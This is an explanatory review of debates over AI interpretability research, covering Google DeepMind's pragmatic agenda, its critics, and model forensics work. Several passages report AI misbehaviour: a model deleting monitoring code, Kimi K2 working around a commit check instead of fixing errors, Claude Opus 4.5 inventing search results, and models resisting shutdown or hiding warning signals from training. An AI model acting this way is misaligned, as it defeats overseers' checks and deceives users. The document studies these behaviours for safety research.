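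Bushnaq's example of what a mature science can do also needed correcting. He suggested that LIGO, the detector that found gravitational waves, had to work on the first build, and that deep knowledge of physics made this possible. A reader replied that the first LIGO ran from 2002 to 2010 and detected nothing. Its builders used what they learned about sources of noise in the upgrade that succeeded. This history supports the more modest view that people can use theory to decide what to build but learn much of the rest from failure. That view is less comforting for anyone who believes alignment must work the first time. Bushnaq doesn't expect the science to be ready in time, and wants humanity to find a way to delay.

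### Whether anyone could understand a whole model

A reader of Gao's essay objected that full understanding of a model is impossible. If full understanding means that one person can answer any question about the model, that person would have to hold far more detail than a human mind can. Looking up only the details relevant to each question wouldn't be enough, because to be certain of an answer, the person would still have to rule out hidden structure anywhere else in the model that might overturn it.

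An advocate could settle for good evidence instead of certainty. The reader was once more hopeful about this, but found that good evidence is hard to get from networks. When researchers disable some components, others take over, and some attention heads push against the answer the model is about to give. The reader also wondered why anyone would still call such a modest goal ambitious, but wanted this research to continue, partly because much of it seemed likely to stay useful for very different systems.

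The objection succeeds against the goal of complete understanding, which Gao's own essay allows may be impossible. It has less force against Bushnaq, who wants to understand whatever lets GPT-4 do things that nobody could program in 2006. He guesses that a large part of its weights stores facts and common sequences of words, which he can leave out because programmers already knew how to build databases then. That understanding might fit in a textbook, but it would not let someone who has to approve a particular model for release rule out a hidden flaw in it.

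Another reader defended Gao by arguing that ambitious work could ultimately achieve more. Many practical safety methods find a warning signal inside a model and then train or select models that don't produce it. This rewards models for hiding the signal. Astral Codex Ten explains how this can happen without the model intending it. If developers penalise a model for activations that point in its "cat" direction, but predicting text well still requires the concept, training may store the concept elsewhere. Researchers who understood the mechanism could fix the cause of a problem instead of suppressing its warning signal. The reader also thought, more tentatively, that deep understanding might be harder to evade.

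A high ceiling matters only if the work gets far enough to benefit from it. The same reader thought this plausible because AI could do much of the labour, and guessed that critics mainly doubted it would succeed in time. Some of the most useful new tools offer no understanding in Gao's sense. Astral Codex Ten describes systems that researchers train to translate a model's activations into plain English. The translations can be impressively informative, but they are sometimes guesses. Nobody knows how the systems produce them, so Gao's warning about methods that work for unknown reasons applies here too.

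In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), the Stanford researcher Christopher Potts argues that AI urgently needs scientific theories, and compares people who deny this to epidemiologists who see no need for genetics. But he could not name a clear success for interpretability in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and, as far as is publicly known, fixed it without examining its circuits. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects such tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

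### Ngo and Shah on how progress happens

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, defended basic science in the comments under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the Google DeepMind team's December 2025 statement. The team asks researchers to start from a theory of change, an account of how their work would help AI turn out well. Ngo replied that this is nearly impossible for the most important breakthroughs. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. He worried that starting from a theory of change discourages the open-ended curiosity behind many great discoveries.

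Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, answered that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, so people who think such work can reduce the risk from AI should favour it. His example was monitoring the reasoning that models write before they answer, which he thinks could make the difference between catastrophe and safety. When Ngo rephrased his complaint as engineering replacing science, Shah replied that "engineering" in this sense includes much of what most people call science.

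Both men were partly arguing against positions the other did not hold. Ngo doesn't believe that everyone will die unless researchers work out intelligence from first principles, and he puts the chance of catastrophe below 50%. He thinks people can be confident that safety work does more good than harm only if it aims at something principled. In his view, mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations, the mathematical study of ideal decision-makers, are about the only parts of AI safety that qualify. He thinks engineering might still reduce the risk, but only with luck. Shah agrees that any single engineering project might backfire, but he says the same of scientific projects, and he expects incremental work as a whole to reduce the risk substantially.

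Neither offered data, and their historical claims don't conflict. Most progress can be incremental even if the greatest discoveries come as surprises. Newton, Darwin and the microscope are remembered successes, so they don't show how often open-ended research succeeds. They mainly disagree about whether practical safety work does more good than harm. Shah found it odd to doubt this while thinking catastrophe unlikely. He argued that if the outcome could go either way, many ordinary improvements should be able to change it.

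*What just happened?*, Ngo's retrospective on the alignment community, helps explain his doubts. He writes that the community failed to stop the boundary between alignment research and work on making AI more capable from gradually eroding. That is a serious reason to doubt that well-meant engineering helps, but it applies to interpretability as well. Potts answers people who think interpretability has produced nothing useful by pointing out that the discovery of induction heads, which let a model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in a text, led to better designs for language models. Researchers made that discovery while trying to understand how transformers work, so even principled research can speed up the technology it is meant to make safe.

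## The case for tying the science to safety tasks

The Google DeepMind team whose plans Ngo and Shah were debating once shared much of Gao's ambition. It hoped to reverse-engineer networks almost completely, from their weights to the algorithms they carry out. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team announced that it had given up this goal and would instead work on problems that matter for the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people). It would judge its progress by results on specific tasks.

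Nanda had already been moving in this direction. According to Rob Wiblin's summary of Nanda's July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should be enough to muddle through if other techniques fill the gaps.

Full reverse-engineering had made disappointing progress, and models had become far more interesting to study. Earlier models did nothing that looked like scheming, so researchers who worried about it had little to examine. The team thinks AGI within two to five years is a serious possibility, and favours work that would be useful by then. But its members would want frequent feedback even if AGI were twenty years away, because they think people make faster progress when they can tell whether they are succeeding. They give the same advice to researchers who only want to understand networks, who could ignore the advice about safety goals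 but would still need objective tests of their ideas.

In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda argued that an objective task helps researchers find out whether an insight is true, but that they need a task that tracks something they care about to find out whether it is also useful.

### From a safety goal to a proxy task

A focused project starts with a goal for future AI systems, which the team calls a North Star. Researchers can't experiment on systems that don't exist yet, so they choose a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the goal. If the goal is to detect deception in future systems, the task might be to catch current models lying in situations that arise naturally, such as when a user asks a model whether it faked its test results. Researchers first have to find such cases and establish that the model was being deceptive. The team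 thinks it would be reasonable to delay work on lie detection until better examples are available.

A proxy task is good if success at it would make researchers believe they were closer to the goal. But they can get better at the task without getting closer to the goal. For example, a lie detector might react only when a model writes something like "I should lie now" in its reasoning. It could score perfectly on a set of clumsy lies and miss a model that deceives strategically. The team therefore wants researchers to keep looking for ways to succeed at the task without making progress toward the goal, and to change the task when they find one.

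Proxy tasks can also measure understanding, but some can be solved without much of it. In one experiment that the team recommends, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. The colleagues had a set of training documents, a small fraction of which were obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to a clever text search. The team admires the work but doubts that such a search would find a real hidden goal.

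A project by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, which the team supervised, went more smoothly. Developers sometimes can't remove a misleading cue from their training data. The pair tried to stop a model from learning such a cue when every training example contained it, without changing the data. After several ideas failed, they succeeded by removing the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training. This can also prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely.

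Once researchers have a task, the team wants them to try the simplest methods first. They can reword the prompt, read the reasoning the model writes before answering, train a probe, steer the model, or begin its answer with words like "My secret plan is". The team admits that interpretability researchers, itself included, tend to prefer sophisticated techniques. But when it studied models that resisted shutdown, it only needed to read their reasoning and change the prompt, and Anthropic's best method for suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a steering vector from a single pair of prompts. The team welcomes complicated methods if they beat the simple ones on the same task.

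Later work supports this rule for at least one problem, finding how two models differ in behaviour, for instance before and after an update. Some researchers train sparse autoencoders to find these differences, while others have a language model describe them in words. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026), which Nanda co-wrote, found that simple versions of the language-model approach are competitive with sparse autoencoders.

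### Guardrails for curiosity

The team agrees that curiosity can produce important insights, but thinks the field already has too much curiosity-led work. It worries that researchers easily mistake a satisfying problem for an important one.

It therefore advises researchers to explore settings that look useful for several reasons at once, such as reasoning models, real cases of worrying behaviour, and the question of whether models have goals or beliefs. It excludes toy networks and very small language models, whose quirks may not appear in larger ones, and models deliberately trained to have a particular flaw. Projects on these need an especially convincing goal and task. By this standard, Nanda's clock-face network and Gao's sparse transformers would both need special justification.

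Researchers should also set a time limit before they begin, and the team itself aims for two weeks. During that time they can follow whatever interests them, though the team suggests stopping every few days to ask what the big idea is. At the end, they look for a task that would validate what they think they have found, ideally with help from someone outside the project. If they can't find one, they should move on. They may extend the limit once. An appendix gives a looser version of the rule, in which researchers can treat the two weeks as a check-in and deliberately choose to continue if they still have ideas or see signs of progress.

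The validating task can be as modest as predicting that a certain intervention will have a certain effect, and researchers may choose it after the fact. But they should be able to state the result without interpretability terms. The team finds it more convincing if a steering vector made from prompts about evaluation causes a model to commit blackmail more often, because anyone can see whether a model has written a blackmail threat. It is less impressed by a sparse autoencoder feature that has causal effects and seems, from the passages that activate it, to represent evaluation awareness, since that label depends on interpretation. Even with the blackmail result, researchers still have to rule out other explanations for why the steering worked.

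### What reasoning training teaches

One of the team's worked examples is a project by Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin on what a base model learns when it is trained to become a reasoning model. A base model has only learned to continue text. A reasoning model has had further training that leads it to write out a long chain of thought before it answers, and it does much better at hard mathematics.

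Most existing tools work badly on reasoning models. The team estimates that a model with about 50 layers can perform about 100 sequential steps to produce one token, but about 100,000 over a 1,000-token chain of thought. An attribution graph treats the earlier text as fixed, although the model wrote much of it. The program also picks tokens partly at random, so if researchers edit one sentence and let the model continue, it may write something completely different.

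Venhoff and Arcuschin started with a simple comparison. They took text written by a reasoning model and measured, at each position, how much the two models disagreed about the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

Here p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the two models give to token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the models agree exactly, D is zero.

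The base and reasoning models made nearly the same predictions at most positions. The large differences clustered at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders its approach. When the researchers had the base model continue from "Wait", it backtracked fairly well. This suggested that the base model could already backtrack but didn't start doing so at the right times. The researchers call their account of these steps "stylised", so the real project was probably less tidy.

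Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested the idea by building a hybrid of the two models. To sort the steps that reasoning models take, they first collected 430,122 sentences of reasoning about exam questions, averaged the activations over each sentence, and trained very small sparse autoencoders (5 to 50 features) on these averages. Between 10 and 20 categories, such as checking a result or applying a known formula, described the sentences reasonably well. For each category, they trained a steering vector that made the base model more likely to write what the reasoning model had written in sentences of that category. They also trained one general vector on random samples of reasoning to capture its overall style.

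In the hybrid, the base model writes the answer while the reasoning model reads along. When the reasoning model's activations indicate that a certain kind of step should come next, the program adds the matching vector to the base model's activations. The base model's weights stay the same. If the base model lacks only a sense of timing, the hybrid should do nearly as well as the reasoning model. The researchers measured how much of the gap it closed:

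recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning − base)

The best result came from the base model Qwen2.5-32B and the reasoning model QwQ-32B on MATH500, a set of competition problems. The base model solved 63.4% of them, the reasoning model 86.4% and the hybrid 84.4%. The hybrid recovered 21 of the 23 points separating the two models, or 91%, with steering on only 12% of the tokens. Other pairs did worse, and one based on Llama-3.1-8B recovered 3.5% of the gap on the same problems.

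The control runs make the 91% less impressive. The general vector alone raised the base model's score to 76.8%, so almost two-thirds of the improvement came without any vectors for particular kinds of step. Adding those vectors but choosing the kind of step at random gave a score of 77.8%, so choosing the right step at the right moment added less than 7 of the 21 points. Besides supplying the timing, the reasoning model had some influence over what the base model wrote, because the program tried each vector at several strengths and kept the token to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability.

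Venhoff and colleagues posted these figures in October 2025, and some have since changed a great deal. In a revised version for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, the recovery for QwQ-32B on MATH500 is only about 14%. They now report about 76% for models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and about 11% for distilled models, which learn by imitating another model's reasoning. The idea that training mainly teaches timing therefore has good support for some reasoning models and very little for others. The researchers could discover this because they had tested their idea in a way that could show it was wrong.

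*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) offers some independent support. It compares a small base model with a stronger reasoning model word by word and finds that about 8% of the words account for most of the gap between them. These words tend to come very early in the answer, when the model is deciding how to approach the problem. Choosing a good plan at the start may therefore matter more than reconsidering later, in passages that begin with "Wait".

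### Lindsey's way of working

Jack Lindsey, the first author of Anthropic's paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, leads a team of five that follows its curiosity more freely. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team picks an interesting question or a strange behaviour and experiments with features, probes and steering until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research, and he is wary of focusing on them too much.

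One of his projects, led by Christina Lu, began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot presents to its users. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal. They had nothing to measure until they noticed that the direction along which their data varied most seemed to correspond to the Assistant. They could then test whether keeping the model's activations high along that direction made the model harder to trick into breaking its rules, without making it less capable. The Google DeepMind team accepts that the project might have gone nowhere if Lu and her colleagues had started by looking for proxy tasks.

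A strict two-week limit could easily have ended this project. The team thinks Lindsey's freedom is justified because his group has a good chance of coming across something interesting and has excellent "research taste", a sense of which leads are worth following. The group is often among the first to examine the internals of a new frontier model, and it can see private data such as training transcripts. The team expects that many of its readers lack these advantages.

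It's easy to check whether a researcher has access to a new model, but harder to judge their taste. People usually infer taste from past successes, which newcomers don't have. As a compromise, the team suggests that newcomers pick a tentative task, explore for a few days and change the task if something better turns up. The team worked this way on transcripts from the training of its own model, Gemini 3 Pro. It set out to find strange behaviour and found, among other things, expressions of frustration such as "My trust in reality is fading". Its members say the work was much less productive before they had a goal.

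### Scheming or confused

The team's main use for its narrower kind of model biology is to tell a scheming model from a confused one. Suppose a model deletes the code that monitors it. If it was only trying to make a program run faster, its developers could require a person's approval for destructive commands. If it meant to escape oversight, it would look for a way around that rule, so the developers would need stronger and more expensive measures.

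The companion post from Google DeepMind describes the aim as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". To prove a model safe, researchers would have to show that nothing inside it could lead to scheming in any situation. The team thinks interpretability is poorly suited to such a proof because it is good at finding the main factors behind a behaviour but weak at explaining the behaviour completely or precisely. To investigate one incident, researchers only have to weigh the evidence for and against a few explanations. They may also have to use that evidence to persuade sceptical people to make sacrifices.

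The team acknowledges that this is an easier problem, and that people who solved it still would not know what to do about a model that seems aligned but might be deceiving them. An investigation can start only after someone has caught the model doing something wrong, so investigators would have nothing to examine in the case of the well-behaved schemer that Gao worries about.

This question became its own research area in 2026, with Nanda and his colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan among those working on it. *Model Incrimination* (2026) provides six environments where researchers can practise finding out why a model working as an agent did something worrying. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* (2026) calls the work "model forensics" and defines its two main verdicts. A bad action is misalignment if the model knew it went against the user's intentions and did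 it anyway, and a mistake if the model caused harm without realising it.

The post lists ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have more benign explanations. Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results when the real ones contained defamatory claims about Anthropic, apparently because it took those claims for a kind of attack it had been trained to ignore. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often treats a test as a puzzle to solve by unconventional means, or as a simulation without consequences. These cases are a good reason not to infer bad intent from a bad action, but they can't show how often the benign explanation is right, because the researchers chose them for having one. A benign explanation also doesn't make a behaviour harmless, since a model that wrongly believed it was in a simulation could do real damage.

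One of the group's investigations shows how the method works. The researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic check to some code and commit a small file. The check blocked the commit because the code already contained many errors. In 13% of runs, the model disobeyed its instructions by working around the check instead of fixing the errors. It often wrote in its reasoning that fixing them would be a lot of work.

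If Kimi was avoiding effort, it should have taken fewer shortcuts when there were fewer errors, and it did. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have advised other people not to fix the errors, and it never did. To look for misalignment, the researchers let Kimi choose how broad a review of its work would be. A model that wanted to hide a shortcut should have preferred a review too narrow to catch the shortcut, but Kimi did not. The researchers concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment.

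They are right to call this conclusion tentative. The model might have recognised the test or failed to understand the choice. It might also have known that the user would disapprove and not bothered to hide what it did, which would be misalignment by their own definition. Such laziness doesn't fit neatly under scheming or confusion, so investigators may need more than these two categories.

Lindsey raises the deeper difficulty that a model may not have one coherent motive. One circuit might drive an action while another represents disapproval of it. The researchers try to avoid this problem by counting as a motive any simple factor that helps explain what a model does across many situations. Shah points out that they also depend on reading the model's chain of thought to come up with explanations, and future models may reason in a form that people can't read. The group expects its methods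 to work on powerful AI systems but not on a superintelligence.

### Methods or findings

The team also claims that research on today's models contributes to safety mainly by validating methods, because most facts about a current model won't help anyone deal with a very different future one, but the methods used to find them might. For example, Javier Ferrando and Oscar Obeso were studying false answers when they came across features that seem to indicate whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing. Steering with these features could make the model invent an answer instead of declining to give one. The team values this finding more as evidence that sparse autoencoders can uncover things researchers weren't looking for than for what it shows about false answers.

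This assumes that methods outlast findings, and the team's own experience is mixed. Steering, which researchers were already using on language models in 2023, was still useful on Claude Sonnet 4.5 two years later. But the team spent much of its time in 2024 on sparse autoencoders before making them a lower priority, and its members say that most interpretability tools don't carry over to reasoning models.

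Some findings last too. If reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, that should also hold for later models trained the same way. The team allows for such cases and counts the hybrid model as a contribution to understanding. The ten alarming behaviours likewise involve models that companies will soon replace, but together they give developers a reason to investigate the next incident before deciding what it means. The team's claim is more convincing for isolated facts about one model's features than for findings about what a common kind of training does.

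Both methods and findings are more likely to remain useful if the first dangerous systems resemble current models. The team expects this, at least if AGI comes soon. It accepts that people who expect very different systems will see less value in its work, but thinks they should also be less excited about nearly all experimental safety research.

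## The case that this research diverts effort from safety

The Google DeepMind team wants interpretability researchers to choose better problems, but some people who worry about AI would rather have fewer interpretability researchers. They complain that the work has achieved little, that the people doing it could achieve more elsewhere, and that it may help companies build more powerful AI. These complaints need separate answers, partly because the first weakens the third. If interpretability never works, it can't speed up AI much, and the better it works, the more seriously people have to take the risk that it will.

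### Poor returns

The best-known criticism is Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). Nanda had published a list of theories of impact (much the same as theories of change) for interpretability. Segerie thought the list gave one kind of research too many purposes, and that anyone who wanted to achieve one of them should work on it directly. He especially doubted that interpretability would help predict future systems or catch a model deceiving its developers. Researchers mostly used it to explain behaviour they had already seen, and had shown little ability to predict anything with it. He also thought AI safety needed new concepts more urgently and that interpretability was unlikely to supply them, which is nearly the opposite of Bushnaq's view.

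Segerie has since admitted that sparse autoencoders worked better than he expected, and that "out of reach" was too strong a phrase for detecting deception. But he still couldn't name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical goal on a realistic model. Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 comes close to being an example. The Google DeepMind team writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it can't think of another method it would expect to do better at suppressing evaluation awareness in that model. The team doesn't count the project as mechanistic interpretability, though, because the goal was to change the model's behaviour, not to understand it. So Segerie could be right about mechanistic techniques and still have underrated the value of working with a model's internals.

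In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) gave a reason to expect little from this research. They were responding to Amodei, who had just called for an MRI scan for AI. They argue that neural networks, like the weather, are complex systems in which huge numbers of parts affect one another weakly, and forecasters don't follow each molecule of air. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, but people can only use a vastly shorter explanation. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built something much smaller. A short explanation also has to leave out rare, awkward cases, which they point out are often the dangerous ones.

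Hendrycks and Hiscott also call the returns from this research "roughly nonexistent" and cite a history of disappointments. In 2015 researchers began to generate images showing what activates a single neuron in an image classifier, but neurons often turned out to respond to several unrelated things. Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision. A 2020 test found that some of these maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values, so those maps can't have shown what the model had learned. In 2021 another group saw a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they switched to a different collection of text. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that handled one task,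 and those parts did worse after a slight change to the task's format. More recently, sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at spotting harmful requests.

This history is a good reason to be wary of attractive pictures. To their credit, interpretability researchers ran these tests on their own methods, but they took a long time to make such tests routine. The Google DeepMind team had a similar experience with sparse autoencoders. It predicted that classifiers built on their features would work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Results like this led the team to make sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

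The argument from complexity proves less. Weather forecasters can ignore individual molecules because physicists worked out which larger-scale quantities to follow instead, such as pressure and temperature. Nobody has yet found the equivalent quantities for language models, and finding them is a large part of the purpose of model biology. A partial explanation of a model can also be useful, as the investigation of Kimi's shortcuts showed. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* answers the more technical worry that a network could hide deception so well that no inspection would reveal it. The essay accepts that this is possible in principle, but argues that behaviour real networks acquire through training is unlikely to be as well hidden as a well-encrypted message.

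Hendrycks and Hiscott still want people to look inside models. They recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or weakens them. Hendrycks helped develop this method, and they credit it with making models more honest and harder to attack. It is closely related to steering and belongs to model biology in the broad sense. Hendrycks and Hiscott reject the hope of building up an explanation from neurons and circuits, but they would still give that work some resources, though fewer than it gets now.

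It is harder to say how much of a model an explanation has to cover. Sceptics and supporters of the research debate this in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue from when GPT-4 was new. As in Gao's test, researchers replace part of a model with an explanation's predictions. They score the explanation by how much better the model then does than it would with that part frozen at its average. On this scale GPT-2 Small, a weak model from 2019, is already most of the way to GPT-4, because simple things like basic grammar account for so much of the score. An explanation could therefore recover 90% of GPT-4's performance without covering anything that makes GPT-4 more worrying than GPT-2. The sceptics estimate that explanations of large models would have to reach about 99%. The supporters' best example was an account of one attention head in GPT-2 Small, which stops the model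 from copying words it shouldn't. That account recovered 77% of the head's contribution, or 30–40% in a more specific version.

The optimist replied that a stronger model may be much better in a few crucial places, which researchers could study directly, and probably isn't slightly better everywhere. The evidence for this came from much smaller models, though, and the sceptics' percentages were rough too. The sceptics' argument is strong against any plan to certify a model as safe by listing everything inside it, but much weaker against finding out why a model did one particular thing. Even the sceptics thought mechanistic interpretability was a reasonable bet for some resources. They criticised Segerie for extending his pessimism to less ambitious work on model internals, and for not making clear that speculative bets can be worth funding without a clear theory of impact.

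### Whether the field has too much curiosity

Even if interpretability produces something useful, the same people might have done more good elsewhere. The Google DeepMind team makes a mild version of this complaint when it expects curiosity-led basic science to attract more people than its value justifies, because many researchers find it the most appealing kind of work. Hendrycks and Hiscott similarly think mechanistic interpretability stays popular because AI attracts mathematically minded people, who like the idea of a complete, detailed understanding. They also suspect that its popularity owes more to the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic funders than to its results.

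Published counts don't settle whether the team is right. Wiblin wrote in 2025 that the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that pragmatic interpretability occupies the equivalent of 30 to 60 people working full time. These figures fit the team's impression that most of the field isn't pragmatic. But the review lists the same names and figure under *Other interpretability*, so the estimate may include other work too. And researchers who aren't pragmatic in the team's sense aren't necessarily following their curiosity. Someone who spends a year making sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately has a fixed target, though it has no clear link to safety. The team admits that it finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded.

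Even a good count of curiosity-led work wouldn't show that there is too much of it, because that depends on how valuable the work is. The team concedes that basic science might have heavier tails, meaning that a few of its results are valuable enough to outweigh all the projects that come to nothing. Its members disagree about how much priority undirected work should have, though they agree that some of the field should do it. Their advice is for the next researcher deciding what to work on, who they think is more likely to spend too long on an unproductive idea than to abandon a great one. They think the hard part is telling which ideas are great.

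If nobody can tell in advance which projects will be great, though, strict time limits will end some of those along with the bad ones. The team's partial answer is to let researchers stay with one difficult problem, provided they try a new approach when two weeks on the old one have led nowhere. That works for problems that can be tackled in short attempts, but the team accepts that some research, such as developing new network designs, needs longer ones.

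### How much time there is

The value of a rare, large success depends on whether it comes soon enough to use. An invented example shows how much this matters. A focused project has a 50% chance of producing a benefit of 1 within a year. An open-ended project has a 2% chance of producing a benefit of 100, but only after eight years. If there is no deadline, the expected benefits are:

focused: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

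open-ended: 0.02 × 100 = 2

The open-ended project is four times as good. Now suppose that a result only counts if it arrives before AI becomes so powerful that people can no longer use the result to change how things turn out. Say the focused project has a 95% chance of being in time, and call the open-ended project's chance q. The open-ended project is then better only if

2q > 0.5 × 0.95, which means q > 0.2375

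To be as good a choice as the other project, the open-ended project needs roughly a 24% chance that eight years is soon enough. If the risk of running out of time were a steady 5% each year, that chance would be 66%, and the open-ended project would be clearly better. For the two projects to tie, the risk would have to rise to about 18% in each of the seven later years.

The answer depends just as much on the odds of success, which nobody knows for real projects. If the open-ended project had a 0.5% chance of success instead of 2%, the two projects would tie without a deadline, and the focused one would be better under any serious deadline.

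The Google DeepMind team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, which would leave room for an eight-year project, but it gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI will arrive in two to five years. The team also wants frequent feedback, which counts against long projects regardless of when AGI arrives. The example omits this consideration because it treats the project as something that either succeeds or fails after eight years, whereas a good long project would show signs of progress along the way.

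People's choice of project can depend on how fast they expect AI to advance. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that eight years is soon enough would value the open-ended project at 1, about twice as much as the focused one. Someone who puts that chance at 20% would value the open-ended project at 0.4 and prefer the focused one. They could give a new researcher opposite advice even if they agreed completely about how neural networks work.

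AI might also shorten the eight years the open-ended project takes, since researchers already use it to label features and carry out some investigations. If it cut that time to four years and the yearly risk stayed at 18%, the chance of finishing in time would rise from 24% to about 52%, and the project would be worth more than twice as much as the focused one. But AI can also speed up the research that makes AI more powerful, so open-ended work gains only if AI speeds it up more. If AI doubled the speed of both, the deadline would arrive in half the time and the comparison between the two projects would not change.

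It's unclear which will benefit more. Experiments on an existing model usually take much less compute than training a new one, so a large team of AI researchers could run many of them. But open-ended research is hard to specify, almost by definition. An AI told to improve its score on a proxy task can see whether it is succeeding, but it would learn nothing from Gao's strictest metrics, which give every method zero. If humans left the slow science to AI, as some people may conclude they should, they would depend on AI systems to explain how AI systems work and would need a way to check the explanations.

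### Whether understanding speeds up AI

Segerie also warned that interpretability good enough to help with safety could help make AI more capable. This has happened on a small scale, and Potts lists several cases. The discovery of induction heads led to designs such as H3 and Based, which replace much of the transformer's attention with operations that need less computation. H3's designers used simple tests modelled on induction heads to find out what earlier efficient designs couldn't do, then changed the design so that H3 could do it. Register tokens came from a study of image models. Researchers noticed unusually large activations at unimportant patches of background, apparently because the models were using those patches as scratch space. The researchers added spare tokens, called registers, for the models to use instead, and the models improved.

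It's hard to say how much such findings have helped the leading models, since companies keep most details of their designs secret. Segerie later decided that he had probably been wrong about this harm, because interpretability had not significantly boosted capabilities. He still wouldn't be very surprised if it one day led to a new kind of AI that learned from much less data. The documented cases support that view, since they show that understanding can lead to better designs, but not that it has changed the overall pace of AI.

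Interpretability could speed up AI development without improving any model, by enlarging the market for AI. Amodei writes that some businesses, for example in high-stakes finance, don't use AI because nobody can fully set the limits of its behaviour and a few mistakes could be very harmful. He expects interpretability to help such businesses adopt AI, which he counts as a benefit. But a larger market also means more money to train the next model, so someone who wants AI development to slow down might see wider adoption as a drawback.

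Much safety work speeds up AI, because a model that reliably does what people want is also a better product. The objection that interpretability speeds up AI therefore counts against it only if researchers would otherwise do something that speeds up AI less. It is a better argument for going into regulation than for switching to another way of making models do what people want.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and cryptocurrency and for his long involvement in AI safety, would hesitate to encourage more people to follow their curiosity, even those already in AI safety. He was replying to Ngo's defence of open-ended science in a comment under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Dai agreed that curiosity often drives important discoveries, but asked whether it was not also "what got humanity into its current mess". He thinks it was the main driver of AI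 progress until perhaps the last few years, when money and power became more important. He thinks he has been lucky or skilled in what he finds interesting, but suspects that even his early interest in cryptocurrency may have done more harm than good.

Dai is especially worried about what he calls illegible problems, which Forethought describes as crucial issues that hardly anyone has noticed. Interpretability could make these worse. If researchers fixed every fault that a company's leaders knew about, the leaders might release a system sooner, with the unnoticed faults still in it. People who choose problems because they are interesting may not consider this risk. People who choose proxy tasks may also overlook it, since a task has to be about a problem that someone has already noticed.

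Ngo answered with a different history. He argued that researchers in the first decades of AI really were trying to understand thinking, and that deep learning took over when the field put that aim on hold and pursued results that were easier to measure. He suspected, but had not checked, that many researchers had avoided deep learning because it explained so little about how thinking works. He also admitted that it is easy to fit a story like this to the facts afterwards.

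Ngo's account partly defends interpretability researchers, because they are asking the question he says the field dropped. But researchers who discover how a network does something can't control who uses the discovery, as the designs based on induction heads show. Dai would instead have researchers reason more carefully about consequences before choosing what to work on. When Ngo asked for cases in which such reasoning had made the world better, Dai struggled to think of really good ones, and said this was because humans are very bad at this kind of reasoning. Ngo replied that people who are very bad at something should prefer strategies that don't require much of it.

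## Whether trained networks have a stable structure to discover

An anatomist can learn about frogs in general by dissecting a few, because frogs are much alike inside. Researchers who study language models, whether out of curiosity or for safety, hope to learn about models in general the same way. But each model starts training from its own random weights, so researchers can't assume that models are alike inside.

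### A strange science

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call interpretability "the strange science". Natural sciences such as physics explain physical phenomena by experiment, while formal sciences such as algebra prove things about abstract systems. Interpretability researchers mostly work like natural scientists, even though a neural network is a mathematical function that people made and so looks like an object for formal science. They make observations, form conjectures and try to refute them, rather than prove theorems, because they want to know why a network gives good answers to questions that weren't in its training data.

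Interpretability researchers start with the exact mathematics of a network and have to find out what it means, whereas physicists usually start with an observation and look for the mathematics that describes it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could explain what they saw.

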